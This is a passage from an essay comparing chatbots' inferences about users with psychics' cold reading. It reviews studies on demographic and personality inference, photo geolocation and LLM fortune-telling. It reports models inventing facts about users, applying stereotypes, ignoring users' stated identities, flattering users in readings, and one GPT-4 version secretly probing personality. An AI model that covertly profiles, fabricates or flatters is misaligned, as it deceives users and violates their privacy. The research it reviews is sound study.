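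By the researchers' count, about a third of all donated messages contained personal information, mostly about work, studies and habits. Only 1.5% of those messages stated an age, and 0.3% stated a gender. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages that a language model flagged as explicit self-descriptions, such as "I am 25" or "as a mother". They then used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024, to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

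They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of the model's "female" guesses that were right (0.76), and recall is the share of women that the model identified as female (0.50). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.61 here. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Each overall score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. The conventional classifier in the table is a statistical program that Zaman and Garimella trained on the same users' vocabulary, style and topics.

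| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| F1, conventional classifier | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| F1, always guessing the largest group | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Share correct, Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Share correct, always guessing the largest group | 43% | 66% | 40% |

Given a person's entire ChatGPT history, the model identified gender correctly 76% of the time, a modest gain over the 66% it would have scored by always answering "male". The F1 scores make that gain look larger because always answering "male" scores zero on the women. On age, the model barely beat the conventional classifier. The country result is the strong one, especially since the model could name any country in the world and wasn't told that there were only four to choose from.

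It is less clear how much of the country result counts as inference. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed place names too. But according to their methods section, they used the name-recognition program only to audit what people disclosed, and only on English messages. A question about a bank in Lagos may therefore have stayed in. The Brazilians also tended to write in Portuguese, which is a strong but obvious cue.

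Zaman and Garimella repeated the test on growing portions of each history. With the first 5%, perhaps fifty messages for an average donor, the model got 59% of countries and 73% of genders right. Among users it eventually classified correctly, the median share of the history it needed was 5% for country and gender, and 70% for age. The gender result is partly misleading, because a model that defaults to "male" classifies men correctly from the first message, whatever that message contains. For women the median was 20%, and the model identified only slightly more of them from all their messages (50%) than from a quarter (46%).

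For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had search and viewing histories from Google and YouTube, the kind of record advertisers have used for two decades. ChatGPT histories best predicted age, education and voting preference, Google searches best predicted gender and income, and YouTube searches best predicted religion. For gender, Google searches scored 0.90 and ChatGPT histories 0.88. The best score for voting preference was only 0.52, which suggests that Hyman's advice about predicting votes is too optimistic, at least for India.

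### Whom the model misread

Llama misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It failed to name the right country for 47% of the Pakistanis and 25% of the Nigerians, but for only 5% of the Indians. Of the 200 users whose country it missed, it placed 98 in the United States and 15 in Britain, though none of them lived in either country.

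The model wrote a short justification before each guess, and Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of these. It repeatedly associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and up-to-date interests with young people. All four associations would mislead it about a fifty-year-old woman in Karachi who asks about cybersecurity in good English. A model's stated reasons aren't always the real cause of its answer, but the errors here are the kind we would expect from these reasons.

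Zaman and Garimella rightly call these associations stereotypes, but some are also informative. When the model guessed "male", it was right 79% of the time, well above the 66% it would have got by guessing "male" for everyone. In the invented example above, which has the same share of women as this group of users, a guesser who follows Bayes' rule perfectly still misidentifies every woman. "45 or over" would also seldom be the best guess when fewer than 6% of users are that old.

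The American guesses are harder to defend. "American" might be a fair first guess about an unknown person who writes fluent English, but the model had whole histories it could have used to correct that guess. Zaman and Garimella blame training text that is mostly Western. If they are right, the model applied one population's base rates to another. They also object to treating the errors as random noise, and the results support this objection. A rule can be right on average and still make most of its mistakes about the same groups of people.

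The statement "I'm a woman" is better evidence of a user's gender than a question about Linux, but chat models don't always go by what the user says. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave chat models artificial conversations containing stereotyped cues, and examined both the models' answers and their internal activity. The models inferred the user's demographic group from the cues, and for several groups the inference persisted even when the user explicitly claimed a different identity. The researchers largely fixed the problem by steering the models' internal activity towards the identity the user had stated.

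This study also suggests why users can fail to notice inference. A chat system seldom tells a user that it has inferred she is a woman in Lagos. It may give prices in naira or adjust the level of an explanation, and she feels that it understands her situation.

### What newer models do with three facts

Llama-3.3-70B is far behind the models that most people now use, so those models would probably score higher. Before their main study, Zaman and Garimella compared four open models on samples of 100 guesses. The smallest got 68% of countries, 62% of genders and 38% of ages right. Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 83%, 76% and 51% for Llama-3.3-70B. Staab and colleagues had found the same trend in 2023, when the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2 scored 51% and 66% on the Reddit profiles and GPT-4 scored 85%. However, Zaman and Garimella warn that commercial models may score lower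 if their developers have trained them to refuse such requests.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) also tested how far newer models go beyond their evidence, using twelve models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers made up or borrowed 150 fictional users and gave each model three facts about each one, typically an occupation and a hobby or two. The model then had to write something personal, such as a dating profile, a gift suggestion or a description of the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted each claim about the user into one of four classes, and a human checker agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

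| Class of claim | Meaning | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | 26% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step beyond it | 32% |
| Stereotype | Rests on the user's group or occupation | 11% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the three facts | 31% |

For every model, between 35% and 49% of claims fell in the bottom two classes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest shares, at about 35%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest. The share also depended heavily on the task, at 27% for choosing a gift and 59% for describing the apartment.

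These figures measure how readily a model fills a gap and presents the result as knowledge. They don't show that the newer models guess badly, because nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts about his job and hobbies without inventing things, and Sun and colleagues count an unsupported claim as a fault even when it happens to be true of the fictional user. A cold reader does the same when he guesses at a suitor, except that he watches the client's face as he speaks. In the dating profile or the gift note, the user gets restatements, sound inferences and inventions in the same tone, and an invention that happens to be true will look like the most impressive inference.

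Asking a model to sort its own claims is not a reliable remedy. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge classed 49% that way. In a small trial over eight rounds of conversation, most of the models kept adding inferred facts to their notes on the user, and those that added them fastest almost never deleted any. The trial is weak evidence about commercial products because it had only two fictional users and the instructions told the models to preserve earlier entries. But it does show how a guess could end up in a stored file as though the user had said it.

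### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI uses attribute inference to decide which version of ChatGPT a person gets. Its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person is active and the age of the account. *Our approach to age prediction*, which OpenAI published as the rollout began in January 2026, also lists the user's stated age. Users the system classifies as under 18 get the version for teenagers, and adults placed in it by mistake can verify their age to have the restrictions lifted.

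How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of accounts that belong to minors. Suppose that share is 10%, and the system correctly flags 90% of minors but wrongly flags 10% of adults. (These figures are invented, not OpenAI's.) Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the people it restricted would be adults, even though it classified 90% of all users correctly.

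Mistaking a minor for an adult doesn't do the same harm as mistaking an adult for a minor, so a company can choose which error to risk as well as improve its guesses. In a statement on Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*, OpenAI says it will default to the under-18 version if it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. It accepts that some adults will have to prove their age so that fewer minors are treated as adults. A fortune-teller makes a similar choice when he keeps a risky guess to himself, though he does it to protect his reputation.

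### Voices and photographs

Chat systems that accept speech and pictures regain some of the cues that Hyman's readers took from a client's voice, posture and hands.

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) played more than 22,000 recordings, mainly from public lectures, to thirteen models that accept audio. They asked each model about eight attributes of the speaker and checked the answers against biographies and other records.

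| Attribute | Average of the nine open models | Best of all thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% |
| Health | 43% | 50% |
| Age | 31% | 50% |
| Social stratum | 27% | 47% |
| Accent | 26% | 54% |
| Income | 26% | 61% |
| Weight | 25% | 44% |
| Education | 15% | 58% |

The models could tell men from women, as most people can over the telephone. Wang and colleagues' claim that such models effectively profile social attributes holds for a few of the models at best. The high scores for income and education both come from one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and picking the best of thirteen models for each attribute will inflate the result.

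As a check, the researchers asked the same questions with an empty recording. Some of the weaker models, including one called MERaLiON, gave much the same spread of answers with or without a voice. Yet MERaLiON had the second-best score for income, at 52%. It was probably giving a stock answer that happened to suit this set of lecturers, which is closer to a Barnum statement than to an inference. The stronger models changed their answers when they heard a voice. When they had only a transcript, accuracy fell below random guessing, so the models' correct answers came from the sound of the voice rather than the words.

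Refusals make the models' scores harder to compare. GPT-4o-Audio, an OpenAI model, declined every question about weight and 63% of those about gender, so its low scores reflect its refusal policy as much as its ability to infer these attributes from audio. Telling six of the other models not to infer personal attributes made them refuse much more often on most questions, but they still refused less than 1% of those about gender.

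Photographs reveal location in particular. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of test images within a kilometre of the true location and 58% within 25 kilometres. GPT-5-mini placed 17% and 48% within those distances. Both are smaller, cheaper versions of models that newer ones have since surpassed. Gemini-3-Flash's median error was 9 kilometres, but its mean error was 521 kilometres because a minority of its guesses were very far off. A guess on the right street and one on the wrong continent may look equally confident to the user.

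A model can infer where a photograph was taken from the same cues a well-travelled person would use. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) lists landmarks, lettering, architecture, road signs, vegetation and terrain as evidence, and describes a method that compares several analyses and chooses the place that best explains all of them. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites studies in which models inferred demographics, social and economic status and lifestyle from innocuous-looking pictures, and built more detailed profiles from several pictures than from one. A user who uploads photographs of a broken gate to ask how to mend it may also be showing the system her house, her car and the street behind them.

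## Judging personality and mood from what a user writes

Researchers can check a guess at someone's age or country against a record, but there is no such record of whether a person is conscientious or easily upset, so psychologists mostly ask them. The most widely used scheme, the Big Five, describes personality with five broad traits. People rate statements about themselves on a questionnaire, usually from 1 to 5, and their answers give a score for each trait. The sample statements here come from the BFI-10, a ten-item version of the questionnaire.

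| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative, keen to try new things | "has an active imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, responsible, careful | "does a thorough job" |
| Extraversion | Outgoing, sociable, energetic | "is outgoing, sociable" |
| Agreeableness | Trusting, kind, cooperative | "is generally trusting" |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | "gets nervous easily" |

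Studies of whether a language model can judge personality nearly always compare its judgments with people's scores on a personality questionnaire. A good questionnaire gives steady results. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) cites a study in which 416 people took a long one twice, 13 days apart, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.92. But a questionnaire measures how people see themselves. If a man wrongly believes he is organised, a model that correctly judges him to be disorganised will be marked wrong.

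### What a correlation means for one person

These studies report the correlation, r, between people's questionnaire scores and the model's ratings of them. Each person's score and rating are converted to the number of standard deviations above or below their respective averages, and r is the average product of the two numbers. It is 1 if the ratings rise in a perfectly straight line with the scores, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and negative if the model tends to give higher ratings to people with lower scores.

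Suppose extraversion scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model's ratings correlate with those scores at 0.4. If the model rates a woman one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of her score is 3.4, and about two-thirds of people with her rating will score between 2.5 and 4.3. Without the model, the best estimate would be 3, with about two-thirds of people scoring between 2 and 4. The model's rating therefore moves the estimate a little and hardly narrows the range.

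| Correlation | Reduction in typical error | Chance of telling which of two people scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 86% |

(The middle column is 1 − √(1 − r²), and the last is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. Both assume bell-shaped scores.) A correlation of 0.4 is respectable in personality research, where it can reveal patterns across hundreds of people. But when used to guess whether a single user scores above or below average, it gives the right answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

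### Spoken thoughts and video diaries

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in Nature Human Behaviour. They used recordings of more than 160 people in two samples, one saying whatever came to mind and the other keeping short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models read the words and answered personality questions as each speaker would, without training on examples ("zero-shot"). The models' average scores agreed with people's self-ratings better than individual models' scores did. Wigler and colleagues give the correlation for the first sample as 0.415, which is enough to tell which of two people scores higher about 64% of the time.

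Wright and colleagues conclude that this level of agreement equals or exceeds several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others who know them. The models' scores also predicted emotions, stress, social behaviour and whether a person had received a psychiatric diagnosis or sought treatment, according to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release on the study. These links matter because they go beyond the questionnaire, although people also reported much of this information themselves.

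The press release opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends, but later acknowledges that the study did not test how AI compares with their judgements. Wright and colleagues collected no ratings from the participants' friends and relatives, and took the benchmark from other research.

Even if they had collected such ratings, a closer match with self-ratings wouldn't have shown that the models knew people better. If your sister thinks you are lazier than you admit, her ratings will match your questionnaire less closely, but she may be right. The models read only what people chose to say about themselves, which is likely to resemble their questionnaire answers.

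One earlier study did collect friends' ratings for some of its participants. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook updates from each of 1,000 people, and the inferred scores correlated with self-ratings at 0.29 on average. Facebook friends had rated 68 of these people, and their ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.30. The models roughly matched the friends, but 68 is a small group, the friends answered only ten questions, and some may have barely known the person they rated.

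### Mood from one day to the next

When a chat system seems to notice that its user is having a bad week, it is judging her present state, which is a different task from judging her lasting traits. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, studied both with 108 people from the video-diary project. Each day for two or three weeks, participants spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event. They also rated their symptoms on an 81-question survey. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read each transcript and scored five kinds of difficulty, including negative emotion, withdrawal from others and antagonism.

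The models' scores correlated with the daily self-ratings at 0.42 on average when comparing different people, and at 0.28 when comparing a person's days with that person's usual level. Negative emotion was the easiest to detect in both comparisons, with correlations of 0.61 between people and 0.43 between days. A model with a correlation of 0.43 would correctly pick which of a person's two days had more negative emotion about 64% of the time.

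Several details make these results less like mind-reading. The instructions asked participants to say how they had felt, so the models often had direct statements of feeling to work from, not just indirect cues. The researchers also recruited a balance of people with and without a history of mental health treatment, and people are easier to tell apart when a sample includes many at both ends of the range. When Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' scores with a separate questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation fell to 0.28.

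The models' agreement with the clinical interviews is more impressive, because a trained interviewer rated each participant independently of the diaries. The models' scores for negative emotion correlated with the interviewers' at 0.54. Their scores for antagonism barely correlated with the interviewers' (below 0.15), but the participants' own daily reports of antagonism did no better. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't mention such behaviour when they talk about their day, though they will admit to it if asked. A chat system has the same limitation if its user talks at length about her worries and never about how she treats her colleagues.

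### Interviews that revealed very little

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wright and colleagues. They had 555 interviews with American adults about recent experiences, and complete answers to the ten-question BFI-10 from 518 of those adults. Three models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek, predicted each person's answers. The highest correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and many were close to zero. All three models had negative correlations on whether a person was outgoing and sociable, which one might expect an interview to reveal.

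The models' answers in these interviews were very consistent but had almost no validity. When the researchers repeated the test with another small OpenAI model, it gave most people nearly the same scores each time. A user who asks a chatbot about her personality twice and gets the same answer may take this as a sign that the answer is right.

The questionnaire's low reliability explains part of the gap between these weak results and Wright and colleagues' correlation of 0.415, but not the correlations around zero. The BFI-10 has only two questions per trait, and Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, put its reliability in the same sample at between 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. Random noise in a questionnaire multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so 0.415 would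 shrink to between 0.27 and 0.35.

The age of the models doesn't explain much either. The 2026 study also tried the newer GPT-5 mini, which scored 0.16 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for agreeableness and slightly below zero for the other three traits. Wright and colleagues averaged seven models, which cancels out some of their individual errors but can't produce a signal that none of them has. All of these models are older or smaller than the best available now, and nobody has shown how the best current models would do on these transcripts.

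Training on examples made a large difference. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and scores of about 414 participants and tested it on the other 104. In the better of two runs, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. This suggests that the interviews contained the information but the models without fine-tuning failed to use it. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that agreement with self-reports rose with customisation and that zero-shot scoring did worst.

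The 0.72 could, however, reflect differences between groups rather than judgments of individuals. The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Each study had its own questions, so the speaker's group is clear from the transcript. If the groups' average scores differed, a trained model could do well by recognising a firefighter and predicting the firefighters' average. In one of the researchers' own checks, a simpler statistical model predicted scores at least as well after training on 82 people as on 414, as one would expect if it had learned something as coarse as group membership. Zhu and colleagues offer a technical explanation for that result, and they may be right, but correlations within each group would be much better evidence that the model can judge individuals.

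Much of the gap probably comes from what people talked about. The diarists described how they had behaved and felt during an event they chose, whereas the interviewers steered people towards firefighting, illness or injury. Zhu and colleagues also suggest this as a possible reason. Length can't explain the gap, since the interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words and two weeks of one-minute diaries come to about 1,800.

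In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) show how much the conversation matters when the model and the questionnaire stay the same. They randomly assigned 566 people to chat with one of three versions of GPT-4 for 15 messages each. Participants then completed a 60-question personality survey, and GPT-4 rated their personalities from the transcripts.

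| GPT-4's instructions | Average correlation with self-ratings |
|---|---|
| Draw out the user's personality without revealing this | 0.44 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 |

The version with the best result did something close to a cold reader's fishing. The last row is closest to ordinary use, and its result of 0.12 is barely better than guessing. A regular user writes far more than 15 messages, which should help, though the returns diminish. In Peters and Matz's Facebook study, 20 updates gave much of the accuracy of 200.

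*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used real chat histories. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain shared more than 62,000 chats, and that a model trained on them identified traits with up to 60% accuracy. How good that is depends on how many categories the model had to choose from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time if the choice was between above and below the median, and 33% of the time if it was among three equal groups. The 60% is also the highest result, so accuracy was lower for other traits.

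Language models can express personality in text and detect it there. Wigler and colleagues had one model write life stories for characters based on 290 real people's questionnaire results, and another model recovered the scores from the stories with an average correlation of 0.75. The first model was given detailed descriptions of each trait, so its stories show personality far more plainly than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. In everyday chats, the limit may be less the model's skill than what people happen to reveal.

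### Accuracy about the average person

A description can be mostly right about someone even if nothing in it is specific to her. Psychologists therefore distinguish two kinds of accuracy. Normative accuracy is how well a description of someone matches the average person, and distinctive accuracy is how well it captures the ways she differs from the average.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
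|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| David | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a reader gives all four people the same description from the bottom row. For each person, he is exactly right about three of the five traits and one point off on the other two, so his average error is only 0.4 points. Ana would probably be satisfied with her description. Yet it misses everything that sets her apart from Ben, namely that she is more organised and less outgoing. The description has perfect normative accuracy and no distinctive accuracy, much like a page of Barnum statements.

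A second reader sees every difference between the four people but rates everyone one point too low on every trait. He gives Ana 3, 4, 1, 3 and 1. His average error of one point is more than twice the first reader's, and Ana may well reject his description as unfair. But on every trait where the four people differ, his ratings correlate perfectly with their ratings of themselves. The first reader gives everyone the same ratings, so no correlation can be calculated for them.

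Real models make both kinds of mistake. In the 2025 interview study, GPT-4.1 Mini had its smallest error on openness, about 0.54 points on the five-point scale, but its correlation there was no higher than 0.15. Its ratings were no more accurate than giving every participant the average score, which would have been off by about half a point because people's openness scores had a standard deviation of only 0.63. DeepSeek had the lowest errors on several individual questions but some of the weakest correlations. Zhu and colleagues therefore warned that numerically close ratings alone don't imply meaningful psychological inference.

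In the Facebook study, both GPT models rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than those people rated themselves, but still ranked them better than chance. Models can also err by rating people too favorably. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes research in which six chatbots and ten people judged the writers of short self-descriptions. The chatbots tended to rate the human writers' openness and self-esteem higher than the human judges did.

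### Agreement across people and the feeling of being understood

A positive correlation across many people is evidence of real inference because a stock description can't produce one. To reach a correlation of 0.4, a model has to give higher ratings to the people who score themselves higher. Participants in these studies filled in the questionnaires without seeing the model's ratings, so flattery or goodwill would not have raised the correlation.

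A correlation doesn't show that the model has read anyone's character closely. Women score higher than men on neuroticism, for instance, so a model could achieve some correlation just by inferring the writer's gender from the text. Peters and Matz tested for this by standardising the inferred scores within each gender, and then within each age group. The correlations hardly changed, so in their study at least, the models had inferred personality from more than gender and age.

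A single user who feels understood has much weaker evidence, because she judges one description after reading it, usually without seeing what the system would have written about somebody else. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* that she might learn little from her own judgement. Their 33 participants had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions such as where they would like to travel, then took a 50-question personality test. They rated the accuracy of both sets of results trait by trait, and both averaged about 4 out of 5.

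But the two sets of results often disagreed. Their correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. At those levels, they would put about one person in three on opposite sides of the average for a typical trait, though sometimes by a small margin. People who thought the questionnaire was accurate also tended to think the chatbot was, so they may have been judging personality results in general more than the differences between these two. No one was shown a stranger's profile for comparison, so we can't tell how accurate people would have rated a wrong one.

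Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods statistically equivalent for three of the five traits, because the average scores did not differ significantly. But similar averages don't show that the two methods gave each person similar scores. If the chatbot had given every participant the group's average score, the difference would have been zero. The correlations are better evidence, but with 33 people they are imprecise. The 0.38 for agreeableness is compatible with anything from about 0.04 to 0.64.

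The pleasantness of a conversation doesn't show how accurately a chatbot is judging a user's personality either. In the three-way GPT-4 experiment, the version that secretly probed for personality was twice as accurate as the one that just got to know people. Peters and colleagues found no systematic difference in how natural, pleasant, engaging or humanlike users thought the two were.

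## How the user helps the reading succeed

In most of the personality studies, people had no chance to help the model look accurate. But in a live reading, the client's reaction to each statement shapes the next one.

Roe describes this process as a tree. The reader raises a topic in general terms, such as a worry about health, and watches the client. If she leans forward, he says something narrower, perhaps that the worry concerns somebody in the family. If she frowns, he softens the statement or goes back to his list and tries money. After several rounds he has moved from trunk to branch to twig and can say something very specific. The client tends to remember that statement and not the steps that led to it. A reaction that amounts to yes or no carries at most one bit of information, but with ten of them the reader can pick one story out of 1,024, using only information the client gave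 him.

Fishing gives the psychic more information from each exchange because the client answers in words. Roe reprints an invented dialogue in which a psychic says he is getting something about a car crash, and the client says it was her brother. The psychic says the brother's shoulder hurts, but she corrects him, saying the injuries were to the head. He agrees and says the head and shoulder are hurting. He then guesses that the brother wasn't wearing a seat belt. After she confirms this, he asks how he could possibly have known about her brother's crash. In a real session, he would change the subject and wait before repeating what she had told him, so that she would forget she was the source.

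### The same loop in a chat

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager about moving to a four-day week. The chatbot drafts the email and adds that she seems to have a lot on her plate, which is a safe guess about anyone who wants to work less. She replies that her father's hospital appointments are always on Thursdays. The chatbot remarks that looking after a parent often falls to one person. "Tell me about it," she writes, and mentions that her brother hasn't visited since Easter. The next thirty messages are about a spreadsheet. Then she asks what the chatbot has noticed about her, and it replies with a short character sketch.

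| Claim in the sketch | Where it entered the chat |
|---|---|
| She looks after her father | She mentioned his appointments; the chatbot guessed the rest, and "Tell me about it" confirmed it |
| Her brother keeps his distance | She said that he hadn't visited since Easter |
| She holds the family together | Nowhere; it is a flattering summary of the two facts above |
| She feels guilty about wanting a day to herself | Nowhere; it is a guess that would suit many carers |
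| She finds it hard to ask for help | Nowhere; it is a Barnum statement, in a chat that began with her asking for help |

The chatbot could not see the user's face. A palmist who sees a frown can change course mid-sentence, but a chatbot gets no reaction until it has finished its reply. That reaction is in words, which can carry far more than a nod, and the chatbot has an exact record of them in its context window. Here the delay came from the spreadsheet, and nobody had planned it. The record can also help the user, who can scroll up and find the message about Easter, while a palmist's client has only her memory.

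### The client's interpretation

Some readers openly ask the client to help interpret the reading. In one manual that Roe quotes, the reader explains that he sees only pieces of a jigsaw, so a vision of somebody crushed by a house might mean a friend is behind with the mortgage. Roe also retells a story from the magician James Randi, who appeared on a Canadian television show with a psychic called Geraldine Smith. She told the host that she was seeing January, the current month, and something strong to do with a person. The host was sceptical of the reading as a whole, but he remarked afterwards that she had worked out that his birthday was in January, although she hadn't mentioned a birthday.

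Chatbot users also help the reading succeed. A lawyer interviewed for *Divination by Prompt* said her boyfriend, who drives abroad and doesn't know the traffic rules well, draws tarot cards and asks DeepSeek whether he has been fined. Sometimes the answer is that he's okay, sometimes that the police saw him but were too lazy to write a ticket, and sometimes that a ticket is coming. The couple found this incredibly accurate. But the first two answers fit any day when no fine arrives, and he can't find out whether the police saw him.

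Roe, citing his own 1994 study of a tarot reading, warns that there is little evidence for the common claim that clients remember the hits and forget the misses. He says researchers haven't shown that clients recall more of the statements they rated accurate than of those they rated inaccurate. Explanations that rely on selective memory, including part of the one in *Divination by Prompt*, are therefore weaker than they sound. A client might remember every miss but care more about the one statement that addressed her real worry. Researchers could easily test for selective memory with saved chats, by asking users a week later what the chatbot had told them and comparing their answers with the log.

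### Three studies of fortune-telling in China

Users play their part in the reading most deliberately when they use language models for fortune-telling. Besides *Divination by Prompt*, two other 2026 studies looked at this practice in China: *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues) and *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues).

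| Study | Social media | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| *Divination by Prompt* | 232 posts and 23,340 comments on RedNote, which a language model sorted by topic and attitude | 26 users and 6 professional diviners |
| Ling and colleagues | 1,842 posts, articles and comment threads from RedNote, WeChat and the fortune-telling app Cece, collected over three weeks | 22 users |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,045 posts on RedNote and Weibo, which the researchers sorted by hand | 20 users, who also tried out a reading during the interview |

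Most of the people interviewed were young women. In a typical prompt, the user tells the model that it is a master of BaZi, a Chinese system that reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth, and then supplies those details. The studies provide evidence about what users do with readings, but none measured how often the predictions came true.

Users reword the prompt, or ask again, until they like the result. "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it," a 52-year-old business owner told Ling and colleagues. Another interviewee recalculates if the reading seems slightly off. *Divination by Prompt* reports that on RedNote, between 10% and 25% of comments on most topics asked for or shared prompts, and that users advised each other to keep correcting the model when its results were wrong.

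If a user keeps asking for new readings until one satisfies her, the fit of that last reading is no evidence that the system knows anything about her. If each attempt has a 30% chance of pleasing her, five attempts will produce at least one pleasing reading 83% of the time. Human fortune-tellers charge for each consultation and may lose patience, which somewhat limits how often a client can try again.

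Other users repeat the question as a test. Several commenters in *Divination by Prompt* gave up on DeepSeek because three tries had produced three different answers, which is sound reasoning. Others trusted a reading because DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini roughly agreed on it. Such agreement is weaker evidence, since the models may have learned the same rules of BaZi from similar texts. One user pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, which rejected all of it, then pasted the rejection back into DeepSeek, which accepted it. The user concluded that Gemini knew slightly more, but DeepSeek may accept any criticism a user pastes.

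Accurate predictions also reach more people than inaccurate ones. Users are more eager to post about hits, and *Divination by Prompt* points out that RedNote's recommendation system promotes emotional posts and that sceptics rarely join these discussions. Invented figures show how much users' eagerness could matter on its own. Suppose 1,000 users each get a reading, and 100 of the readings contain a striking hit. If one in five of those 100 users posts about the hit, and one in 100 of the other 900 posts about a miss, there will be 20 posts about hits and 9 about misses. About 69% of the posts will then report success for a system that impressed 10% of its users.

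In the data, 10,080 posts and comments expressed belief in the readings and 4,190 expressed disbelief. Plenty of people reported failures, such as a job offer that hadn't arrived by the promised date. But some of the disbelief is suspect, because human fortune-tellers advertise under these posts by complaining that DeepSeek got everything wrong.

Users can apparently enjoy a reading even when they doubt it or notice the flattery. Lin and colleagues classed 61% of posts as positive and 6% as negative, but 36% expressed doubt about the reading's credibility, compared with 28% that expressed trust. Many sceptics suspected that the model was saying nice things on purpose. In the live trials, 17 of 20 participants noticed the model adapting to their tone and expectations, for instance by mentioning a setback and then promising that things would soon improve. Two said they expected or accepted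 this because it gave them confidence.

Seventeen participants also rated their confidence about a future outcome, such as losing weight, before and after the reading. Five didn't change their rating. The average change was 9.5 points out of 100, and the largest was 30. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to say how much the ratings would have changed if people had just thought about the question for a while.

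Lin and colleagues conclude that the readings affected the timing of decisions but not their direction. One participant who was already thinking of resigning stayed on after the model advised against leaving in 2025, another postponed a competition, and a third suspended some investments. I doubt that the distinction between timing and direction matters much to someone who spends another year in a job she wants to leave. The participants' own interpretations also mattered. One turned a warning about her kidneys into a resolution to go to bed earlier. Ling and colleagues found that some people consult the model only after deciding, to reassure themselves that they chose well.

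### Do human ratings reward validation?

Bjarnason suspected that chatbots acquired their validating manner in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Bjarnason argued, without giving data, that the raters are badly paid, seldom know the subject and have no time to check facts, so they reward whatever sounds right. Training would then favour Barnum statements, safe guesses and the other techniques psychics use.

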